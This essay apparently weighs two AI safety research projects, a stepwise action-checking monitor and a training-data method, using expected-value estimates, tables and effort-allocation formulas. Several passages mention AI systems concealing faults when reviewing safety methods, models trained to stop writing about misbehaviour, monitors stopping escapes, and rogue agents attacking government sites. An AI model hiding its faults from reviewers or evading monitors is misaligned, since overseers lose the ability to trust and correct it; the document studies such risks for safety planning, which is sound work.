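New alignment methods can take years to reach products. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that people could train simulated robots and game-playing programs by comparing short clips of their behaviour. More than four years later, in January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, which was trained with this method, its default language model. A crisis can shorten the last part of this process if a method is already running at scale, as OpenAI's monitoring was before the Hugging Face incident. A prototype tested on one mid-sized model is much further from use.

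AI models change in the time before a method is adopted, which can make the method less useful. Learning from human comparisons still worked when researchers moved from game-playing programs to chatbots, because it needs only outputs that people can compare. Other ideas from that period did less well. In 2019, prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values, because leading systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of simulated games. Language models then gained much of that understanding from text, which reduced the need for ways to teach it by trial and error.

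Stepwise checking could become less effective with newer models, because it depends on written steps that reflect what the system is doing. The written reasoning of some newer models is already less useful for monitoring. The researchers could reduce this weakness by having the checker judge each proposed action as well as the text that explains it.

Ageing can be included in the estimate as a half-life. If a prepared method has an even chance of still working after *h* years, and it waits *t* years:

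**P(the method still works) = 2^(−t ÷ h)**

With a three-year half-life and a two-year wait, the probability is 63%. Nobody has measured the half-life of alignment methods, so three years is a judgement, chosen because new models arrive within months but some methods survive several generations.

Saving part of the budget for updates may be worthwhile. Suppose the researchers have a 50% chance of success if they spend all six researcher-years on the prototype, and a successful prototype has a 60% chance of still working when it is needed. The chance of a usable method is then 30%. If they keep one researcher-year to retest and repair the prototype on newer models, the chance of success might fall to 45%, but the chance that it still works might rise to 80%, which would give a 36% chance of a usable method.

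### How fast others could do the work after a crisis

The strongest reason to doubt the value of advance research is that AI may soon do most of it. If AI systems could build the prototype in a few weeks after a warning shot, two years of human work now would save little time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how far the company's coding agents speed up its own research. According to The Rundown AI, in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The models' own improvement may be smaller, because researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. However, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running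 of trained models. Stepwise checking would need a good deal of such code because it changes how a model runs.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

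*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI doubles the overall rate of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from using more computing to train models and partly from better algorithms. If computing grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

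By the same reasoning, ten times the labour with no extra computing for experiments would make the three researchers' project go about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10). Two years of research would then take about seven and a half months. If a crisis also brought ten times the computing, the same work would take less than two and a half months.

AI has been weaker at inventing methods than at carrying them out. In early experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents struggled to find new ideas, perhaps because they concentrated on code changes that others had already proposed. The company then gave newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a research task without internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the best results all resembled ones in the literature. The models also differed widely in which experiments they chose,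 how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

This weakness may not last. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

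The weakness also preserves the value of advance work on some projects more than on others. The central idea of stepwise checking already exists, and what remains is mostly engineering and testing, which AI does comparatively well. Advance work on formal guarantees should keep more of its value, because nobody yet has a good way to model the world outside a narrow task.

Safety research may also speed up less than capabilities research because its results are harder to check. A better training algorithm produces a higher score, but a safety method that appears to work may only have taught the model to hide its faults. A model that reviews the method and reports no problems may have missed one or concealed it. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had this difficulty when they relied on one of the models involved to analyse the evidence. Checking can be much easier in mathematics,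 where OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts because of a sign error the day after releasing them.

Hubinger supports using AI for alignment research but gives several reasons not to put off the hard problems. People will probably still have to do much of the work when those problems arrive. Developers must also align the AI that does the research, which may require solving some of the same problems. People who have never worked on a problem won't know what to ask an AI system for, or how to judge its answers. Finally, companies in a race may not have time to let even a fast system finish. If AI doubles the rate of progress, the 18 months that governments may need to reach an agreement will bring as much progress as three years did before.

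### Estimating the advance contribution

For stepwise checking, three probabilities determine the advance contribution. Let *q* be the chance that the researchers succeed, *a* the chance that their method still works when it is needed, and *s* the chance that someone else would have an equivalent by then. The researchers make the difference only if they succeed, the method still works and nobody else has one:

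**advance contribution = q × a × (1 − s)**

With *q* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.6, the result depends on how much AI speeds up the alternative, in which other people have roughly the 18 months of negotiation after a shot to produce a prototype. The middle row of the table assumes that a third of the original two years goes to checking, which AI can't speed up. Checking therefore still takes eight months, while the other 16 months of work takes five.

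| What AI speeds up after a shot | Time to a prototype | Chance others have one in time (*s*) | Advance contribution | Including the effect on officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Everything except human checking | 13 months | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Everything | 7.5 months | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The last column includes Critch's point about what officials will demand, using the earlier chances of adoption, 10% for long-known methods and 8% for newly finished ones. When AI can do the work quickly, the higher chance for long-known methods provides almost half of the value. The researchers should then care less about finishing every component and more about having a convincing demonstration that officials can see the day after an incident.

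The middle row seems the best guess for late 2026, because agents now do much of the engineering but people still can't trust them to check safety work alone. An advance contribution of 0.16 is somewhat lower than the 0.2 assumed earlier.

Automation also lowers the value of research on methods adoptable now, and leaving this out would bias the comparison. If other developers speed up by the amount implied by the middle row, the three researchers' lead on the training-data method shrinks from six months to just over three. Their advance contribution then falls from about 0.10 to 0.07, or lower if AI also makes everyone else less likely to overlook the method.

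## Comparing the two and dividing the effort

The three researchers now have an estimate for every factor and can compare their two projects. Starting with round numbers makes it easy to see how changing one input affects the result. Every input in this table is illustrative.

| Factor | Stepwise checking | Stepwise checking, adoption less likely | Training-data method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clear warning shot in time | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not needed |
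| Chance of adoption | 0.3 after the shot | 0.1 after the shot | 0.8 without a crisis |
| Advance contribution | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Benefit if adopted | 20 points | 20 points | 5 points |
| **Expected value** | **1.2 points** | **0.4 points** | **0.8 points** |

The two projects are equal if stepwise checking has a 0.2 chance of being adopted after a warning shot. Stepwise checking is ahead at 0.3 and behind at 0.1. Two people who agree about everything else, including a generous 20-point benefit, may therefore choose differently if one is more confident that governments would adopt it.

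The estimates based on evidence are much smaller. The next table also includes the less demanding version of stepwise checking, which uses a probe and a shorter delay. Three of the table's inputs are new guesses: a 1% chance that developers adopt the full method without a clearer warning shot, a 10% chance that they adopt the probe version without one, and a benefit from the probe version equal to 60% of the full method's.

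| Factor | Full stepwise checking | Version with a probe | Training-data method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clearer shot in time | 0.29 | 0.29 | Not needed |
| Chance of adoption after such a shot | 0.10 | 0.25 | Included below |
| Chance of adoption without one | 0.01 | 0.10 | Included below |
| Total chance of use | 4% | 14% | 70% |
| Advance contribution | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Benefit after a shot | 9.4 points | 5.6 points | 2.0 points |
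| Benefit without a shot | 5.2 points | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| **Expected value** | **0.05 points** | **0.10 points** | **0.10 points** |

Both versions of stepwise checking bring a smaller benefit if no warning shot has happened, because alignment is then more likely to be easy. The expected value of the full method is 0.16 × (0.29 × 0.10 × 9.4 + 0.71 × 0.01 × 5.2), or about 0.05 points. The training-data method is worth twice as much. So is the probe version, largely because developers might adopt it even if no crisis comes.

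A tenth of a percentage point is a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe for six researcher-years of work. That would be an excellent return, but the inputs are too rough for the absolute figure to be reliable.

### Which inputs decide the result

On these estimates, full stepwise checking is worth about 0.5 times as much as the training-data method. The table shows how this multiple changes when one input at a time varies between values a reasonable person could defend. Stepwise checking is the better project wherever the multiple is above 1.

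| Input | Low, central and high values | Multiple at the low value | Multiple at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Full stepwise checking* | | | |
| Chance of a clearer shot in time | 0.10, 0.29, 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Chance of adoption after a shot | 0.03, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Advance contribution | 0.11, 0.16, 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Benefit after a shot, in points | 3, 9.4, 16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
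| *Training-data method* | | | |
| Chance of use | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Advance contribution | 0.02, 0.07, 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Benefit, in points | 0.5, 2, 4 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

Someone who thinks dangerous systems are probably less than three years away could use 10% as the chance of a clearer warning shot in time, and someone confident that they are well over a decade away could use 60%. Someone who accepts Tan's argument that a warning shot barely changes a race would use 3% or less as the chance of adoption.

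It takes two optimistic assumptions about stepwise checking to put it ahead of the training-data method, such as a 60% chance of a warning shot and a 20% chance of adoption. One pessimistic assumption about the training-data method is enough to do the same. The researchers should prefer stepwise checking if the leading developers are already writing training documents themselves, or if the documents barely reduce the risk.

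This result is surprising because arguments about crisis-contingent research are mostly about whether a crisis will come and how governments will respond. Those questions matter, but nobody can settle them in a month. The researchers could ask developers' employees whether the developers need their training documents, and they would have an answer much sooner.

Several inputs are likely to be wrong at once. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and each input is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. Then stepwise checking has roughly a one in four chance of being the better project, and about half of the uncertainty comes from the last two rows. The errors are probably not independent, so this estimate shows only that the ranking is far from settled.

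### Why the best answer is usually a division

The comparison so far gives all the effort to one project. That is right only if the sixth researcher-year on a project achieves as much as the first, and it usually achieves less. These *diminishing returns* favour spreading resources across projects. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a donor should fund whichever option does the most with the next dollar, and switch when another option would do more.

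The best division of effort depends on how fast returns diminish. One common assumption is that results grow with the square root of effort, so four times the effort achieves twice as much. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies this assumption to part of an AI company's safety research. In the baseline, half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing that safety research gets. Doubling that share therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan assumed this relationship for a model and did not measure it.

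Let *V_c* be the value of the costly project if it gets the whole budget, and *V_a* the value of the project adoptable now if it gets the whole budget. If the costly project gets a share *x*, the total value is:

**V_c × √x + V_a × √(1 − x)**

At the best division, moving a little effort from one project to the other gains nothing, so the last unit of effort must achieve the same in both:

**V_c ÷ (2√x) = V_a ÷ (2√(1 − x))**

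Rearranging this and squaring both sides gives:

**x ÷ (1 − x) = (V_c ÷ V_a)²**

The best split therefore gives each method a share of effort proportional to the square of its value. In the first round-number case, the squares are 1.44 for stepwise checking and 0.64 for the training-data method, so stepwise checking gets 69% of the effort. In the second, they are 0.16 and 0.64, so it gets 20%. It also gets about 20% using the evidence-based estimates, because it is again worth half as much as the training-data method.

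Dividing the effort this way produces 1.44 points in the first case, compared with 1.2 from stepwise checking alone. In the second case it produces 0.89 points, compared with 0.8 from the training-data method alone.

Returns might diminish faster than this. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) predicts that in fields made up of many unlike problems, such as research, results grow with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount. If *V_c* and *V_a* are the values of doubling the effort on each project, the best split of effort is in the ratio *V_c* to *V_a*. Stepwise checking would get 60% in the first case and 33% in the second. The formula can't hold down to zero effort, where the logarithm is minus infinity, but it is a good reason not to abandon the weaker project.

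If returns diminish more slowly, the division becomes more uneven. For example, when results grow with effort to the power of 0.8, the ratio of the values is raised to the fifth power, and stepwise checking's share of the effort rises from 69% to 88%.

A small team in a large field is close to that situation. Suppose others have already put 100 researcher-years into methods like the training-data one, and the square-root rule applies to everyone's combined work. The team's second three researcher-years would then add only 1.5% less than its first three. Because returns diminish so little, the three researchers may as well put all their effort into the better project. The argument for dividing the effort applies mainly to large funders and to the field as a whole.

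### Set-up costs and minimum team sizes

Some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. *Concave and convex altruism* compares them to the animals in a zoo, which would rather have a whole lion or a whole zebra than half of each. The rule of funding whatever does most with the next dollar fails for such projects, because the first dollar does nothing, however good the finished project would be.

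Suppose that stepwise checking needs two researcher-years of preparation, to build the software that makes a model wait for approval, before it produces any results. That is a third of the team's budget. Assume that the remaining effort has square-root returns and that the whole budget still produces *V_c*. If *f* is the fraction of the budget that goes on preparation, the best total with both projects is √(*V_c*² + (1 − *f*) × *V_a*²). Leaving stepwise checking out produces *V_a*. Including it is therefore worthwhile only if:

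**V_c ÷ V_a > √f**

When *f* is one third, stepwise checking should get a share of the effort only if it is worth at least 58% as much as the training-data method. In the first round-number case it is well above that threshold, and its best share rises from 69% to 85% because that share must also cover the preparation. In the second case it is worth only 50% as much, so its best share falls from 20% to zero.

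A small change in the estimates can therefore greatly change the decision. Stepwise checking should get no effort just below the 58% threshold and more than half of the effort just above it. *Concave and convex altruism* makes the general point that if a project with increasing returns is worth funding at all, it is worth funding by a significant amount.

A minimum team size has a similar effect. If stepwise checking needs at least two of the three researchers, assigning two to it is almost ideal in the first case. In the second case, assigning two gives a total of 0.79 points, slightly less than the 0.80 from assigning none.

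Preparation matters less to a large funder, because someone with 60 researcher-years to allocate would spend only a thirtieth of them on it. If the ratio of the values is still one to two, the best share for stepwise checking is about 23%, or 14 researcher-years, which is enough for a proper team.

Small funders can get the same result by coordinating. Three funders who each pay for a third of a different prototype may end up with no working prototype. The essay suggests pledges that take effect only if enough others contribute, as on crowdfunding sites.

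### When present safeguards prevent a warning

Adding the values of the two projects assumes that neither affects the other, but safeguards in use today may prevent the incidents that would create demand for costly methods. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have warned of the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known warning shot so far. If the company had been running that monitoring in July, the break-in might not have happened.

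Suppose that adopting the training-data method lowers the chance of a clear warning shot from 0.5 to 0.4 and brings a benefit of 5 points, as in the round-number example. Let *W* be the number of points by which a warning shot would lower the probability of catastrophe, through every law, agreement and safety method that followed from it. The reduced chance of a warning shot loses 0.1 × *W* points, so the method does more harm than good only if *W* is above 50. Almost nobody could believe that a single incident would help that much, since 50 points is most of the gap between the best and worst of Greenblatt's plans.

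The answer could be different for a safeguard that hides a danger without reducing it. If a method had a benefit of only half a point but lowered the chance of a clear shot by 0.2, it would do net harm whenever *W* was above 2.5. Training that teaches a model to stop writing about its misbehaviour might fit this description. This possibility is a good reason to research something else, but a much weaker reason to withhold a safeguard that already works.

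The objection to withholding one is that the next incident would harm people who haven't agreed to suffer for better policy. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, writes in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), "I will never hope for a disaster."

Elmore also argues that the disaster would probably achieve little. In the essay's example, an AI system in charge of hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people dispute what it means. Elmore thinks such disasters normally lead to confusion, misattribution and acceptance unless people already understand the danger well enough to recognise it.

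Someone who withholds a safeguard cannot control how large the resulting incident is, and it might be the catastrophe itself. If the decision to withhold it became known, officials would also have good reason to distrust safety researchers just when the researchers were asking them to impose an expensive method.

One of Elmore's readers preferred to speak of hoping for "windows of opportunity", and suggested keeping policy proposals ready for them. This wording avoids wishing for harm, and it describes crisis-contingent research well, since researchers can prepare for a crisis without wanting one.

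Developers can also prevent the harm while preserving much of the warning, because a monitor that stops an escape leaves a record they can publish as evidence for officials. But people may draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied events that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks afterwards. A developer that publishes such a record should therefore explain what would have happened if the monitor had failed.

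Safeguards can also affect how fast developers go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing companies and finds that they race faster when safety research becomes more productive. In one scenario, they raise the share of their computing used for capability research from 50% to 61%. Across the scenarios with more productive safety research, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. If the training-data method lost 30% of its 5-point benefit this way, its value would drop from 0.8 points to 0.56, and the best share for stepwise checking in the first case would rise from 69% to 82%. The change would be smaller if developers also sped up after adopting stepwise checking, though that method itself slows them down.

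### Choices that hold up under disagreement

People who disagree about the chance of a warning shot may never settle the matter, but they can still look for work they would all support. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for governments to do this. It argues that forecasts are too unreliable for the usual approach, which ranks risks by likelihood and prepares for the worst of them. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparing for it left the country without a plan for a disease that spreads among people with no symptoms.

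In their method, planners first collect a varied set of scenarios without trying to judge which is likeliest. They choose three yes-or-no features for each type of threat, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and find a scenario for every combination. They then list abilities a government might need and rate each one in every scenario on whether it applies, whether the government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help and how much harm it would do. Finally, they count the scenarios in which each ability passes a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule requires that the ability help without severe side effects. Another requires that it change the outcome of the crisis, and another applies only to the worst cases.

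In a pilot, most rules produced nearly the same ranking. Getting institutions to act and organising a joint international response came first under almost all of them. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive abilities, under which getting institutions to act passed in 4% of scenarios and cutting off a dangerous system's deployment passed in 32%. If the agreement among the other rules holds up, a government could start work before deciding how much risk it is willing to take.

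The pilot is too small to show that it does. The research team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. Leaving the scenarios unweighted still requires judgement, because whoever chooses the scenarios decides what counts. Mengesha and colleagues also say that the method doesn't allocate resources or specify when to invest in something that only a crisis would require. The method can therefore help the three researchers choose what to build, but they still need to calculate how much effort each project should get.

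The same kind of table works for research. These ratings are illustrative.

| Possible result of the research | No clear shot | A shot, but little political will | A shot and a binding requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data method | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Tests of how often a checking model misses harmful steps | Useful for existing monitors | Useful for existing monitors | Needed to set a standard |
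| Version of stepwise checking with a probe | Perhaps useful | Useful | Useful |
| Full stepwise checking | Not used | Not used | Very useful |

The tests are easy to overlook because both versions of stepwise checking produce them as by-products. Developers that already monitor their models could use the tests next year, and a regulator would need them before requiring anyone to use a checking model. Researchers who disagree about the chance of a crisis could agree to build the tests first.

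Another finding from the pilot is a reason not to prepare one method in isolation. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 abilities at once, so a single gap could ruin the response. Similarly, stepwise checking depends on someone being able to verify that developers use it. If nobody is working on verification, starting that work may be a better use of the next researcher-year.

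A useful rule for dividing the effort is to keep the largest possible regret small. The *regret* of a division is the difference between what it achieves and what the best division would have achieved. Gan uses this measure to choose rules for allocating computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. The table applies it to the two round-number cases, assuming square-root returns and no set-up cost.

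| Share for stepwise checking | Total value if the chance of adoption is 0.3 | Total value if it is 0.1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 47% | 1.40 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 69% | 1.44 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

A share of about 47% minimises the maximum regret and is within about 4% of the best result in both cases. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely and maximises expected value would choose 50%. These figures are close enough that a funding committee split between the two estimates could accept either one without resolving its disagreement.

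The regret rule's answer depends on which cases people include, so anyone who wants more money for stepwise checking can add a case in which adoption is certain. The cases should therefore come from the defensible ranges, and within those ranges most of the weight belongs on the lower chance of adoption.

### Common errors and reasons to estimate again

Most mistakes in these estimates leave a visible trace, so a reader can often find them without knowing much about AI.

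| Error | How it shows in a written estimate | Project it usually favours |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying average chances instead of conditional ones | The chance of adoption comes from today's politics, with no mention of a shot having happened | The one adoptable now |
| Counting developers' reluctance twice | The definition of a warning shot already requires companies to change course | The one adoptable now |
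| Ignoring what developers would do anyway | The estimate has no advance contribution, or sets it to 1 | The one adoptable now |
| Counting crowding twice | A low advance contribution, then a further deduction because the field is crowded | The costly one |
| Crediting one method with the whole response to a crisis | The benefit is close to the total risk of catastrophe | The costly one |
| Treating a prototype as a finished method | The deadline for a shot allows no time to agree on the method and build it | The costly one |
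| Comparing a project with doing nothing | There is no figure for the best alternative | The author's own |
| Adjusting inputs to reach a preferred answer | Successive drafts change several inputs, all in the same direction | The author's own |

The last error is the hardest to prove, because each change may look sensible by itself. It helps if the researchers write down their inputs before multiplying them, and ask someone who prefers the other project to do the same.

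Even a careful estimate goes out of date, so Mengesha and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should trigger a review. They cite US emergency planning as a warning. In the mid-2000s, officials drew up 15 national scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and those scenarios kept shaping the list of abilities the country needed long after the threats had changed.

A possible warning shot is the most obvious reason for a review. Gibson (2026), in *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar*, reported in late September that rogue agents had attacked government sites in Australia and the United States, with the FBI among the targets. The researchers should check whether a person was directing those agents, how much harm they did, and whether senior officials blamed what the systems were trying to do. Even if the attacks don't amount to a clearer warning shot, they are evidence about how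 often one might occur. If a clearer shot happened with enough time left, an already finished prototype would be worth about 0.15 points, three times as much as before.

New rules can change how likely officials are to notice an incident and to act on it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's duty to report serious AI incidents has applied since 2 August 2026. New York's reporting law and the White House's minimum standards are due in January 2027. If the standards include checks on what models do before they act, the chance of adoption should rise. If they cover only paperwork, it should stay the same or fall, because officials can say they have dealt with the problem.

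The researchers should also redo their estimates if a new model's written steps no longer reflect what it is doing, or if an AI system becomes able to build and test the prototype in a few weeks. A successful trial of the probe version would make adoption without a crisis more likely.

The researchers can set numerical thresholds for some of these events. With all other estimates at their central values, full stepwise checking has the higher expected value if its chance of adoption after a warning shot rises above about 21%, or if the training-data method's advance contribution falls below about 0.035. That contribution could fall this low as soon as two or three leading developers announce that they are writing such documents themselves.
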